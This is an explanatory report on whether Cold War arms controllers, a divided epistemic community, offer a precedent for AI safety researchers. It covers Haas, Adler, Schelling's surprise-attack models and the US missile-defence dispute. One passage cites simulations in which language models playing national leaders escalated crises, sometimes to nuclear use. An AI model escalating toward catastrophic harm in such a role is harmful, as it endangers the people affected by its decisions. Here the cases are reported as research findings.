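# Cold War arms controllers as a precedent for divided AI safety experts

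## What an epistemic community is, and why two examples of it differ

Between the late 1950s and the early 1970s, a loose group of American scientists and strategists, whom political scientists call the arms controllers, changed how Washington thought about nuclear weapons. They wanted to make war with the Soviet Union less likely by negotiating limits on weapons, and they accepted that both countries would keep nuclear arsenals for a long time. They disagreed about much else, including how many weapons were enough, what to aim them at, and whether full disarmament was worth pursuing. Some of their ideas nevertheless reached American presidents, then Soviet scientists and officials, and finally the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the two governments limited their defences against each other's missiles.

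AI safety researchers work in companies, universities, institutes and governments to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They have their own disagreements about how likely a catastrophe is, what would cause it and what governments should do in the meantime. Several writers have looked to the arms controllers for lessons. Whether those lessons apply to AI safety depends on why the arms controllers were influential, which political scientists have mostly studied using the idea of an epistemic community.

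### Haas's definition

The idea took its present form in the winter 1992 issue of the journal *International Organization*, which was devoted to it. In its *Introduction*, Peter Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" whose claim to know what matters for policy there carries authority. Members may come from several disciplines, need not be natural scientists, and need never meet formally. Haas expects such networks to be fairly small in practice. Four things hold such a community together.

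Doctors and engineers who study road deaths share values if they agree that saving lives justifies some restrictions on how people drive. They share causal beliefs if they attribute the deaths to the same cause, such as a car's speed on impact, and so expect the same measures to help. They share tests of validity if they accept the same kinds of evidence, such as hospital records and before-and-after comparisons, and reject others, such as a driver's confidence in his own safety at high speed. They have a common policy aim if they use their professional work to pursue the same goal, such as lower speed limits in towns. An engineer who agrees that speed causes deaths but thinks drivers should be free to take the risk belongs to the profession but not to the epistemic community.

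Haas uses these criteria to distinguish epistemic communities from other groups. Economists as a whole share methods and a body of knowledge but not a cause, though Keynesians or the followers of one school of development economics might qualify as an epistemic community. Members of an interest group share a cause but often have no settled view of what leads to what. Haas suggests that if the facts turned against their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on. As an example of such independence, he cites atmospheric scientists employed by industry who kept to their findings about the ozone layer against their company's immediate economic needs.

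The tests of validity are the least obvious of the four criteria, because Peter Haas lets the community set them for itself. The political scientist Ernst Haas, who used the same term, wanted the experts to submit to reality tests that outsiders could share. Peter Haas doubted that outsiders could usually apply such tests, so he settled for internal ones. He accepts that the knowledge these communities agree on may not be true. An epistemic community can therefore be influential and wrong, and evidence that governments followed its advice is not evidence that the advice was good.

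### Why governments ask

Haas ties the demand for epistemic communities to uncertainty. Following Alexander George, a scholar of presidential decision-making, he uses the word to mean that officials must choose without adequate information about the situation, or without the general knowledge to judge where each course of action would lead. Two of his examples are how to avert nuclear destruction and how to respond to a suspected threat to the ozone layer. In both cases, officials lacked an account of how the problem worked and what would follow from their choices. More raw data or better guesses about other governments' intentions would not have been enough.

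Officials often don't notice the limits of their understanding until something goes wrong. In a crisis, they also can't tell which allies or positions will keep them in power, and their standing procedures stop producing sensible results. Experts can then explain causes and effects, warn that a measure in one field will disturb another, draft policies, and help a government work out what its own interests are. The last of these is the most ambitious, because much of international relations theory assumes that a state already knows its interests and only has to pursue them.

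Haas acknowledges that leaders also consult experts to justify decisions they have already made, to put off deciding, or to have someone to blame afterwards. Even then, the experts sometimes get their way. An epistemic community's influence lasts longest when its members take posts in ministries, advisory committees and international secretariats, where they can make their ideas part of routine practice. The distribution of power between states limits this influence.

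He writes that when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts have split into factions, politics has tended to settle the matter more than technical merit has. By that account, the arms controllers should have had little effect.

### Adler's arms controllers

Haas's own case study for the 1992 issue was the ozone layer, and the chemists who warned of its depletion have since become the usual model of how expert agreement leads to a treaty. In the same issue, Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) argued that the American arms controllers were an epistemic community too, although they were a much less orderly group, made up of several factions with common ground against shared rivals. Adler offered the case as evidence that such a community needs less coherence than one might suppose.

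The arms controllers' common ground centred on strategic stability, a condition in which neither of two nuclear-armed countries gains by shooting first, even in a crisis in which each fears that the other is about to. It relies on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them, and a country has a second-strike capability if enough of its forces would survive such an attack to hit back. Strategic stability exists when both countries have that capability, so each side, oddly, has reason to want the other's retaliatory forces to be safe.

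In this vocabulary, arms control means limits that rivals agree on to make war less likely or less destructive, and it may leave most weapons in place. Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons. The two can conflict, since a small cut that leaves the remaining missiles exposed to attack may be worse for stability than no cut.

The arms controllers' main rivals were the war-fighting school, strategists who held that the United States should be able to fight and win a nuclear war. They favoured counterforce, aiming at the enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Adler traces both lines of thought to 1946, when Bernard Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of the American military had until then been to win wars and must now be to avert them. William Borden, in his own book that year, expected the two sides to spare each other's cities and attack military installations, in a war that one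 of them could win.

Two weapons recur in the later disputes. An anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, shoots down incoming warheads. A defence too weak to stop a full first strike might still stop the few missiles that a badly damaged enemy could fire in return, so ABMs can undermine the enemy's second-strike capability. A MIRV is a single missile carrying several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Suppose that an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one missile in its silo. A thousand missiles with one warhead each then threaten 500 silos, while the same thousand with three warheads each threaten 1,500, so the attacker begins to gain an advantage by striking first.

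Adler traces the common idea through five steps, a pattern partly inspired by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on the evolution of concepts. The first is variation, in which rival accounts of the same danger circulate at once, here those of the war-fighting strategists, the arms controllers, and those who wanted abolition or world government. In the second, innovation, a group of experts develops one account into concepts and proposals that a government could act on. The third, selection, is political, as officials adopt some proposals and pass over others. In the fourth, diffusion, the chosen ideas spread abroad, in this case to the Soviet Union, partly through track-two dialogue, meaning talks between experts from rival states who do not formally represent their governments. The final step is a lasting change in how states behave, which Adler finds in the 1972 treaty and the practice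 of negotiation around it.

Haas had warned that anyone who describes ideas as evolving must say who or what selects them. For Adler, it was the American government, which took a theory developed by a group of American experts and made it the basis for negotiating with Moscow. The experts did not have to agree on everything, because the government needed a usable idea with enough support, and people could support the same idea for different reasons. Adler mentions scientists who generally favoured disarmament but agreed to back arms control as a temporary measure. By Haas's criteria, they shared a causal belief and an immediate policy aim with the other arms controllers but agreed less with them on ultimate purpose.

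The strategists' tests of validity look weaker still. Nobody had fought a nuclear war in which both sides had the weapons, so leaders' expectations about one had to come from theories and abstract models. Adler says an epistemic community developed these because they were "scientific" (his quotation marks) and technical in nature. Haas suggests that a community's members could be identified by checking whether the key variables and equations in their models agree. Atmospheric chemists could pass this check and then compare their model with measurements of the air, but the strategists could at best pass the check.

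Some political scientists would deny that the experts mattered much in either condition. Steve Weber, whom Adler discusses, attributed the superpowers' cooperation to their position as joint custodians of the nuclear danger, a function no other state had. If that is the whole explanation, the two governments would probably have reached something like the treaty whatever their advisers believed. Adler replies that a leader cannot learn from position alone how a nuclear war might begin or which weapons make one more likely. The doubt about the experts' influence is still fair, and one national case cannot refute it. Haas recommends comparing countries and periods in which a community was active with others in which it was not, and identifying the outcomes that its influence ruled out.

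### How much agreement is enough

Two decades later, in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Mai'a Cross (2013) argued instead that the more internally cohesive an epistemic community is, the more likely it is to influence governments. She also complained that scholars had barely developed the concept since 1992 and had wrongly narrowed it to scientists. For her, too, high expertise is not enough to make a group an epistemic community. In *The Limits of Epistemic Communities*, Cross (2015) examined the European Defence Agency and the EU's intelligence analysis centre and concluded that neither was one, though both employ high-level security experts.

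Adler asks how little coherence a group can have and still count as an epistemic community, while Cross asks what makes some communities more powerful than others. Their arguments do not directly contradict each other, since a quarrelsome community might be weak in general and yet prevail on the one matter its members agree on. But they lead to different practical advice. Cross's argument implies that divided experts should settle their differences, or at least build a closer professional community, before they expect to be heard. Adler's history suggests that they could leave most of their differences alone and look for an idea that several factions can use.

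The existing research does little to show which of them is right. Claire Dunlop, a political scientist at the University of Exeter, noted that studies of epistemic communities were still relatively few after twenty years, and Cross observes that most of them examine a single case. These cases tend to be successes, and people easily remember a group that won as more united than it was. A better test is to take one community and compare the disputes in which its common idea gave a clear answer with those in which it gave none. If Adler is right about common ground, the arms controllers should have done well when their common idea gave a clear answer, despite their quarrels. If general cohesion is what counts, the content of the dispute should have made much less difference.

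### From nuclear weapons to AI

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2019) brought the precedent into the literature on AI with an article on whether arms control could work for military AI. He drew three lessons from nuclear weapons: norms that take root in institutions can slow a weapon's spread; organised epistemic communities can act as a catalyst for arms control; and many military AI systems will remain prone to accidents that arise from their normal operation, so promises of "meaningful human control" over them are largely inadequate. Maas acknowledged in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the second lesson draws on Adler. He was replying to a post that recommended Adler's article and described the arms controllers as similar in many ways to the effective altruism movement. Maas's word "organised" is slightly closer to Cross's account. He concludes cautiously that the two technologies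 differ in key ways, but that the history is still essential for anyone attempting arms control again.

A more insistent version came in June 2026 in a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argue that arms control reduced earlier catastrophic risks, but that its diplomats and inspectors are not ready for military AI, so AI researchers must take a leading role in the research that would make agreements possible. They choose the nuclear comparison because the stakes are similar, it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements, and people in AI already have intuitions about deterrence. Following Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, they concede that the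 task is harder for AI because private companies lead its development, whereas governments led the nuclear programmes, the product is digital and needs less visible infrastructure, and the technology may change during negotiations.

Much of their evidence of danger comes from simulation, as did that of the early nuclear strategists. In one experiment they cite, five language models, since superseded, played national leaders in imaginary crises. All five escalated, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. A later study of twelve newer models gave similar results. How well such games predict the behaviour of real military systems is open to dispute, as it was with the strategists' models.

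Fujimoto and Benz, like Maas, write about military AI, a narrower subject than the one that occupies most AI safety researchers. They acknowledge this, and complain that a focus on the long-term implications of superintelligent systems may leave immediate military dangers unaddressed. So the call for researchers to lead takes a side in one of the field's disputes.

Fujimoto and Benz's account of verification bears most directly on Haas's criteria. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They measured neutron emissions, which differed because the missiles carried different warheads, and experts on both sides could check the measurement against the same physical standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no counterpart for AI. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer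 neural networks, but their methods do not yet yield conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept.

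## Surprise attack: how divided experts came to share an idea, 1954–1963

The idea that the arms controllers came to share grew out of a question about airfields. In the early 1950s the Strategic Air Command, the branch of the United States Air Force that would have fought a nuclear war, planned to operate many of its bombers from bases in Europe, North Africa and Asia, because most of the bombers could not reach the Soviet Union from American soil and return. Albert Wohlstetter, who had trained in mathematical logic, studied these plans at RAND, a research institute in California that then worked mostly for the Air Force. He and three colleagues completed their main report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, in 1954.

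Analysts had usually asked how cheaply a network of bases could get bombs to their targets. Wohlstetter's group also asked how much of the force would be left if Soviet aircraft bombed the bases first, which made closeness to the enemy a weakness. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper for a wider public, Wohlstetter (1958) estimated that the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield on nearby bases as at intercontinental range, with far less warning. He wrote that the Air Force had already decided to bring many bombers home and use the overseas bases chiefly for refuelling.

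### Why a large force can fail to deter

Most commentators in 1958 believed that nuclear weapons had made general war nearly impossible, because each side had enough of them to ruin the other. Wohlstetter thought that this confused two capabilities. Counting a country's bombers and missiles shows what it could do by striking first, but deterrence depends on its second-strike capability, which is its ability to strike back with the weapons that survive an attack.

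Wohlstetter took an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter supposed that the ten bombers were at ten separate points, in shelters that only a direct hit could break open. He calculated that each bomber had about one chance in a million of surviving the attack. He did not publish his inputs, but the result holds even if the missiles are inaccurate. Ten thousand missiles allow a thousand for each shelter, and if each missile had only a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying its target, the bomber would still have only about one chance in a million of surviving.

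Survival was only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter set for a retaliatory force:

1. It must operate safely and affordably through years of peace.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Its commanders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. Its aircraft or missiles must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission.
5. They must get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
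6. They must destroy their targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

Because the chances multiply, a weapon with a four-in-five chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles would get through about one time in three. Measures that help at one hurdle often hurt at another. Submarines carrying Polaris missiles would be hard to find but also hard to send orders to, and their small warheads would be less effective against a sheltered population. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000, and that it would take about sixty to do the same if the city had good shelters.

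Buying more bombers would not solve the problem either. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile that could destroy it on the ground cost perhaps sixteen million. Even after allowing for misses and failures, Wohlstetter estimated that the attacker had a cost advantage of ten to one or better. He wrote that if each side could destroy the other's forces by firing first, they would be like gunfighters in a Western, and waiting would be extremely risky for either.

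Wohlstetter's argument did not point to any one policy. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary in Air & Space Forces Magazine that reused his title, agreed that deterrence depends on what would survive an attack, and concluded that American strength must therefore be "overwhelming — not marginal". Wohlstetter wanted protected forces and harder choices about spending, and he treated disarmament as secondary. It took a different kind of argument to make the vulnerability of American bombers a reason to cooperate with Moscow.

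### Schelling's burglar

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked at RAND for part of the late 1950s, made that argument in Schelling (1958), *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper that RAND circulated. He reprinted it in 1960 in *The Strategy of Conflict*, cited here in its later edition as Schelling (1980). In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, or that the other fears the same of him, so either may fire first to keep the other from shooting him in self-defence.

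In 1954 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had announced a policy of "massive retaliation" and, as Wilson (2025) recounts, compared it to the way a community catches and punishes burglars. Dulles's comparison involved a criminal and a policeman, but Schelling's two armed people are in the same predicament, and each would be safer if the other were calmer.

Schelling wanted to know whether such fear could reinforce itself between two players who reason correctly. He gave each player a payoff of 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both attack at once. A player who attacks alone gets 0.5, and the victim gets −0.5. Peace is therefore best for both, and neither would attack if each were certain that the other wouldn't.

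He then added a small chance that each player attacks against its own interest, through madness, a mistake or a mechanical failure. Both players know these chances. A player who attacks on purpose gets 0.5 if the rival holds back and 0 if the rival attacks too. A player who chooses to hold back gets an average of all four outcomes, weighted by the chances that either side attacks anyway. The table gives the values for player A, assuming player B has chosen to hold back.

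| Chance that A attacks by mistake | Chance that B attacks by mistake | Value to A of attacking | Value to A of holding back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.64 | Both choose peace |
| 20% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.12 | Both attack |
| 20% | 80% | 0.10 | −0.14 | Both attack |
| 80% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.04 | Both attack |

In the 60 and 80 per cent rows where A is less likely than B to attack by mistake, B would still prefer peace, but it attacks because it can see that A does better by attacking. In general, peace holds as long as each player's chance of attacking by mistake stays below 1 minus the value of a successful surprise attack, which here is 0.5.

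Each player has a fixed probability of attacking by mistake, and the players' worries about each other do not gradually raise it. This surprised readers who expected a spiral. Either both probabilities are low enough that the players can ignore the chain of "he thinks that I think", or at least one is high enough that war is certain. Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when he let the players move in turn.

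His model produced a spiral of fear only when he changed how the players decide. If the householder shoots from nervousness, each sign of fear in one man raises the other's fear, and the chance of a shot keeps rising. A government can behave in much the same way without being nervous, because its warning system may mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. Officers who set the system to miss fewer real attacks must accept more false alarms, and a false alarm may start a war. So when one side makes its system more sensitive, that side becomes more dangerous, and the other has reason to make its own system more sensitive too.

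Whether this process settles depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose a fault adds one percentage point to one country's chance of attacking on a false alarm, and each country answers any rise in the other's chance with a rise half as large. The increases shrink each round, and the total rise levels off at about 1.33 points for the first country and 0.67 for the second. If each country answered with a rise larger than the other's, the totals would keep growing. Even when they level off, both governments would be safer with less sensitive systems, but neither can check what instructions the other has given its officers.

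This difficulty led Schelling to measures that an opponent can see. In one variation, he removed player A's ability to attack by surprise. In the 60 per cent row of the table, A's value from attacking drops to zero, while holding back is worth 0.08, so both players choose peace and are better off. A country may therefore gain by giving up a weapon, or by paying to improve its rival's warning system. Schelling compared the two governments to partners who do not quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

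### What protection changes

An example with figures invented for this report shows why it matters whether weapons are protected. Suppose a country loses nothing in peace and 100 if it is struck first. When it strikes first, it loses 40 if the enemy's forces are vulnerable, because few of them would survive to hit back, and 95 if they are protected. If the chance that the enemy is about to attack is *p*, the country's expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, while its loss from striking first is 40 or 95 whatever the enemy was going to do.

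If the enemy's forces are vulnerable, striking has the smaller expected loss once 100*p* exceeds 40, so the country strikes when it puts the chance of attack above 40 per cent. If they are protected, it strikes only above 95 per cent. Schelling's formula gives the same thresholds. It compares *p*/(1−*p*) with the ratio of the losses from two mistakes, attacking an enemy who would have stayed at peace and failing to attack one who would not. Those losses are 40 and 60 with vulnerable forces, and 95 and 5 with protected forces.

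A faulty radar report that raised a leader's estimate of the chance of an attack from 5 to 50 per cent would start a war if the other side's forces were vulnerable, but not if they were protected. Soviet silos and submarines deter an American first strike because their missiles could survive it and be used to retaliate. An American president who wants Soviet leaders to stay calm in a crisis should therefore want American forces protected, and a Soviet leader should want Soviet forces protected for the same reason.

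The example depends on the costs, which strategists disagreed about. A member of the war-fighting school could argue that with good shelters and accurate missiles, a first strike against protected forces would cost far less than 95. Wohlstetter himself doubted that a nuclear war would mean extinction for whoever started it. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, and he believed that defences might save tens of millions of American lives if deterrence failed.

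### Two groups and one programme

The argument appealed to two groups of American experts with different long-term goals. In *The Arms Debate* (1963), the economist Robert Levine called people who wanted to change policy step by step "marginalists" and those who wanted to replace the whole system of armed rivalry "systemists". Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* draws its epistemic community from two of Levine's marginalist groups.

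The "analytical middle marginalists" were mostly strategists and social scientists like Schelling. They expected the United States and the Soviet Union to go on deterring each other for the foreseeable future, and they regarded agreements with Moscow as part of a sensible military policy. The "moderate antiwar marginalists" included many natural scientists who had campaigned for control of the atomic bomb since 1945. They saw deterrence as a dangerous stopgap and hoped for deep disarmament eventually. Both groups accepted the same short-term programme, which was to protect retaliatory forces from surprise attack, guard against accidents and false alarms, avoid weapons useful only for striking first, and negotiate with the Soviet Union about all of these.

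The compromise demanded a lot of the antiwar scientists. Schelling asked them to consider a country that needs 100 missiles to survive an attack, facing an enemy whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy needs a little over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, the enemy needs more than 2,400. In this model, a treaty that allowed each side 800 missiles would be safer than one that allowed 200. Schelling conceded that the model was too simple to justify an arms race.

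Some of his other conclusions were harder to accept. He considered a missile that can only kill civilians defensive, because it gives its owner no reason to strike first, while one that can destroy other missiles invites a first strike. He thought the United States should look hard for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviet Union found one first, but should hope that the search fails. Peace would depend on each country holding the other's population hostage. Some disarmers could not support this even temporarily, and the war-fighting school objected to protecting Soviet missiles.

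Schelling left open whether the programme led towards disarmament or away from it. He asked whether governments could begin by perfecting their means of retaliation and later give them up, or whether measures against surprise attack meant accepting mutual deterrence as the best achievable outcome. The middle group could live with either answer. The antiwar group needed disarmament to follow eventually, but the alliance was possible because it did not need this yet.

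### An imaginary science

Adler calls nuclear strategy an "imaginary" science because its models described a war that had never happened and that the strategists' advice was meant to prevent. Military historians can study past wars, but nuclear strategists could not use observation to tell which of their games and calculations were right.

Some of the factual assumptions in the debate could be tested. Wohlstetter and the American columnist Joseph Alsop both argued from numbers, but Alsop thought a Soviet first strike would be astronomically difficult. He had counted at least 400 American bomber bases in the NATO countries, and Wohlstetter replied that this was more than ten times too high. The British physicist Patrick Blackett had doubted in 1956 that anyone could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Because of secrecy, he did not know that it was possible.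 Wohlstetter erred in the other direction when he warned that the Soviet Union would have a significant capability for surprise attack by the early 1960s. In September 1961, with pictures from the first reconnaissance satellites, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles.

Corrected numbers could not settle whether the theory was right. If no war came, Wohlstetter could say that the United States had protected its forces in time, the optimists could say that the balance had been robust all along, and a sceptic could say that neither government had ever wanted to attack. A theory that experience cannot contradict may also be convenient, and Wilson holds that stability theory mostly justified policies its supporters already preferred.

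The members of the network at least checked each other's reasoning. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959), Wohlstetter and Rowen thanked more than thirty RAND colleagues for criticism and advice, including Schelling, Brodie and William Kaufmann, an early critic of massive retaliation. Haas would recognise this as an internal test of validity. Such checking could catch an arithmetic mistake, but it would probably miss a false assumption they all shared.

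### Geneva, 1958

The government gave the two groups a chance to work together. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would let each other photograph their military sites from the air. Three years later the two governments agreed to hold a conference of experts on preventing surprise attack. It opened in Geneva on 10 November 1958, four days after the date on Wohlstetter's paper. Five Western and five communist countries took part.

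William Foster, a businessman and former deputy secretary of defence, led the American delegation. Its members and advisers included Wohlstetter and two scientists who advised the White House, the chemist George Kistiakowsky and the electrical engineer Jerome Wiesner. The Americans came to discuss the technical problem of observing aircraft, missiles and troops, while the Soviet delegation wanted to negotiate political measures such as troop reductions in Europe. The conference adjourned on 18 December without an agreement.

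Adler nevertheless dates the epistemic community to this conference. To prepare for it, scientists, strategists and officers had to work out together what a surprise attack would look like, which weapons made one attractive, and what an inspector would need to see. They found that they couldn't answer most of these questions, and many of them kept working on the problem afterwards. On his account, the failed negotiation did more for the community than a modest success would have, because it left members with questions to work on.

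Schelling soon gave reasons to doubt that inspection alone could have succeeded. In the missile age, observers would have to report suspicious activity within hours, and eventually within minutes, without raising false alarms. Inspection could also create an opportunity for surprise attack. Hurricane winds had once disabled much of the American B-36 bomber fleet, and a Soviet inspector on the spot would have known when it was safe to attack. Schelling therefore preferred to combine observation with limits on where and how each country deployed its weapons. His approach moved the discussion from open skies towards arms control in its later sense.

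### From a journal to the government

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences brought the debate together in the autumn 1960 issue of its journal *Daedalus*, edited by the mathematician Donald Brennan. The contributors ranged from Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb and distrusted most agreements with Moscow, to the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who argued for unilateral disarmament. The issue, which also appeared as a book, gave readers a common list of problems and a common name for the field. This allowed people with opposed hopes to argue about the same proposals, though it did not bring them to a consensus.

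Schelling's contribution, reprinted as *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), presented cooperation with the enemy as something a soldier could support. He wrote that measures against surprise attack were compatible with a national military policy and might even improve the country's military position, and he hoped the armed services would eventually back them. In 1961 he and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist, published *Strategy and Arms Control*. They defined arms control as all forms of military cooperation between potential enemies that make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it comes, or reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it.

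Under this definition, a treaty could even let arsenals grow if it served one of the three aims. Supporters of disarmament could read the definition as including their own proposals wherever these reduced the risk of war. This breadth made the definition easy to accept, but left the hardest question, how many weapons were enough, to later disputes.

John F. Kennedy's election in 1960 brought members of the network into government. Wiesner became the president's science adviser, and Carl Kaysen, an economist from Harvard, joined the staff of the National Security Council. Rowen went to the Pentagon, as did Charles Hitch and Alain Enthoven, whom he and Wohlstetter had thanked in 1959. In September 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Kennedy chose Foster as its first director. That month the United States and the Soviet Union endorsed "general and complete disarmament"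 as a goal, but the agency's staff worked on much smaller steps.

These appointments support Adler's account, since Haas had expected a community's influence to last longest when its members take official posts. They also carried the experts' disagreements into government. Kaufmann helped to write the June 1962 speech in which Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, proposed that American missiles should aim first at Soviet forces and spare Soviet cities. Schelling's reasoning suggested that missiles aimed at Soviet forces were provocative. The Navy had begun to develop Polaris in the mid-1950s, before Schelling's paper existed, so the experts were not responsible for the submarines that best fitted their theory, but they had more influence on what officials thought those submarines were for.

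### The hotline

The first agreement to come directly out of the concern with unintended war set up a communications link between Washington and Moscow. Schelling (1960), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, complained that analysts had left accidental war to novelists, who had described more explicitly how one might begin. In 1961 he headed a government study of war by accident and miscalculation, and he was one of several people who proposed a direct line between the two capitals. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had his final offer read out on Moscow radio to save time. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, and a teleprinter link opened at the end of August.

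It is uncertain how much the experts contributed. After waiting for each other's messages in October 1962, the two leaders might have wanted a faster channel even without a theory of surprise attack. But the experts had the proposal ready, with a reason for it that did not depend on trust between the two governments. Both groups of arms controllers could support it because it limited no weapon and left the question of disarmament open.

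Schelling had already explained that such a link could do little by itself. In some emergencies, such as an accidental nuclear explosion on a Soviet base, a quick assurance that nobody suspected an attack might be enough. But a government that feared an attack would usually have no reason to believe a denial, because an attacker would send one too. It would need proof of where the other side's forces were and what they could do from there.

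## The American dispute over missile defence, 1964–1972

Missile defence was a harder test of the arms controllers' influence than the hotline, which did not require either government to give up a weapon. The arms controllers wanted the United States to forgo a system that the Army had been trying to deploy since 1960 and that Congress was willing to fund.

In October 1964 Jerome Wiesner, who had recently left the White House, and Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Pentagon's research, wrote for the public in *Scientific American*, mainly about the ban on nuclear tests. They argued that both superpowers were gaining military power and losing security, and that this dilemma had "no technical solution". They also worried about a successful missile defence, because if only one country had a perfect defence, it could attack without fear of retaliation.

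### Why a shield could be dangerous

Nobody expected a perfect defence soon, but the arms controllers thought that a poor one was dangerous too, because it would help a country that struck first far more than one that waited to be attacked. Suppose, to use invented figures, that two countries have 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, and one of them builds a defence that can stop 100 warheads. If its enemy attacks with everything, 900 warheads still arrive. But if the country with the defence strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, the enemy has only 100 left to fire back, and the defence can stop them all.

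The other country would respond by building more missiles, putting several warheads on each, or adding decoys, such as balloons that radar cannot tell from warheads until the atmosphere slows the balloons down. Its planners could not know how well the interceptors would work, so they would assume the worst and buy more weapons than they needed. The first country would then need more interceptors, and both would have spent a great deal without becoming safer.

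This prediction depended partly on cost. In 1964 Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer working in the Pentagon, led a study that compared the cost to the United States of protecting most of its people with the cost to the Soviet Union of cancelling that protection. At high levels of protection, the Soviet Union would have to spend much less. Kent's result mattered because it came from the government's own analysts, who had no general objection to new weapons.

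Interceptors that protect missile silos help a country's forces survive a first strike but do not shield its people from retaliation, so by Schelling's reasoning both sides should welcome them. But a rival government could not easily tell a defence of silos from a defence of cities. The same radars and long-range interceptors could serve either purpose, and a few sites near silos might be the beginning of a nationwide system.

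### Brennan changes sides

Donald Brennan, who had edited the 1960 *Daedalus* issue on arms control, knew this reasoning well but rejected its conclusion. In *The Case for Missile Defense* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1969), he argued that Americans should prefer saving their own lives to being sure of killing Russians. Two years later he attacked the doctrine of mutual assured destruction in the *New York Times* and turned its initials, MAD, into a term of ridicule.

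Brennan still had a claim to be an arms controller, because missile defence directly served one of Schelling and Halperin's three aims, limiting the violence of a war. He wanted the two governments to reduce their offensive weapons and build defences, so that neither would have to hold the other's population hostage to be safe. He could also point out that Soviet leaders had spoken well of defence, which made it less certain that they would race to overcome an American system.

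The weakest part of his proposal was the transition. As long as both countries kept large offensive forces, a partial defence would create the danger in the example above. His critics expected the reductions to fail if defences came first. But some of the disagreement was about values. Two people could agree on how a war might start and still disagree about how much risk of war to accept in order to save lives if it came.

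### McNamara and Sentinel

Robert McNamara, secretary of defence from 1961 to early 1968, came to share the arms controllers' view. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, gives three reasons why McNamara repeatedly refused the Army's requests. He thought any system deployed early would soon be obsolete. His analysts found that civil defence and better ways of getting American missiles through Soviet defences would save more American lives per dollar. He also feared a race between offence and defence.

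In January 1967 President Johnson consulted the current and former White House science advisers and heads of Pentagon research. York, who was present, later wrote that Johnson asked whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether he should deploy one, and that they all answered no to both questions. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara agreed with them.

Johnson overruled them because he feared that the Republicans would accuse him in the 1968 election of allowing an "ABM gap". In June 1967 McNamara tried and failed to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that both sides should limit defences. China exploded its first hydrogen bomb the same month. In San Francisco that September, McNamara explained why a large defence against the Soviet Union would be futile and would provoke a Soviet build-up, and then announced a small one against China, called Sentinel.

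The historian James Cameron argues in *The Double Game* (2018) that this gap between belief and policy was typical. Kennedy and Johnson privately doubted the nuclear build-up, but they continued with missile defence because they feared the reaction of voters and Congress if they abandoned both the system and the popular doctrine of American superiority. The experts' advice at least affected the size of the system. The Soviet Union could easily overwhelm the defence Johnson got, which by the arms controllers' reasoning made it much less dangerous than the one the Army wanted.

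Ten of the fifteen areas the Army chose for Sentinel were major cities. Residents objected that nuclear-armed interceptors nearby might explode by accident and would give Soviet planners a reason to target the neighbourhood. Scientists whose arguments about stability had made little impression on Congress now had suburban residents as allies. Senators who had voted money for missile defence before the Pentagon requested any began to oppose it.

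### Safeguard and the Senate

The new Nixon administration halted Sentinel in February 1969, and on 14 March Nixon announced a replacement called Safeguard. It used nearly the same equipment, but its first two sites would protect Minuteman intercontinental missiles in silos in Montana and North Dakota. The full plan's twelve sites would also give the whole country a thin defence against a Chinese attack or an accidental launch.

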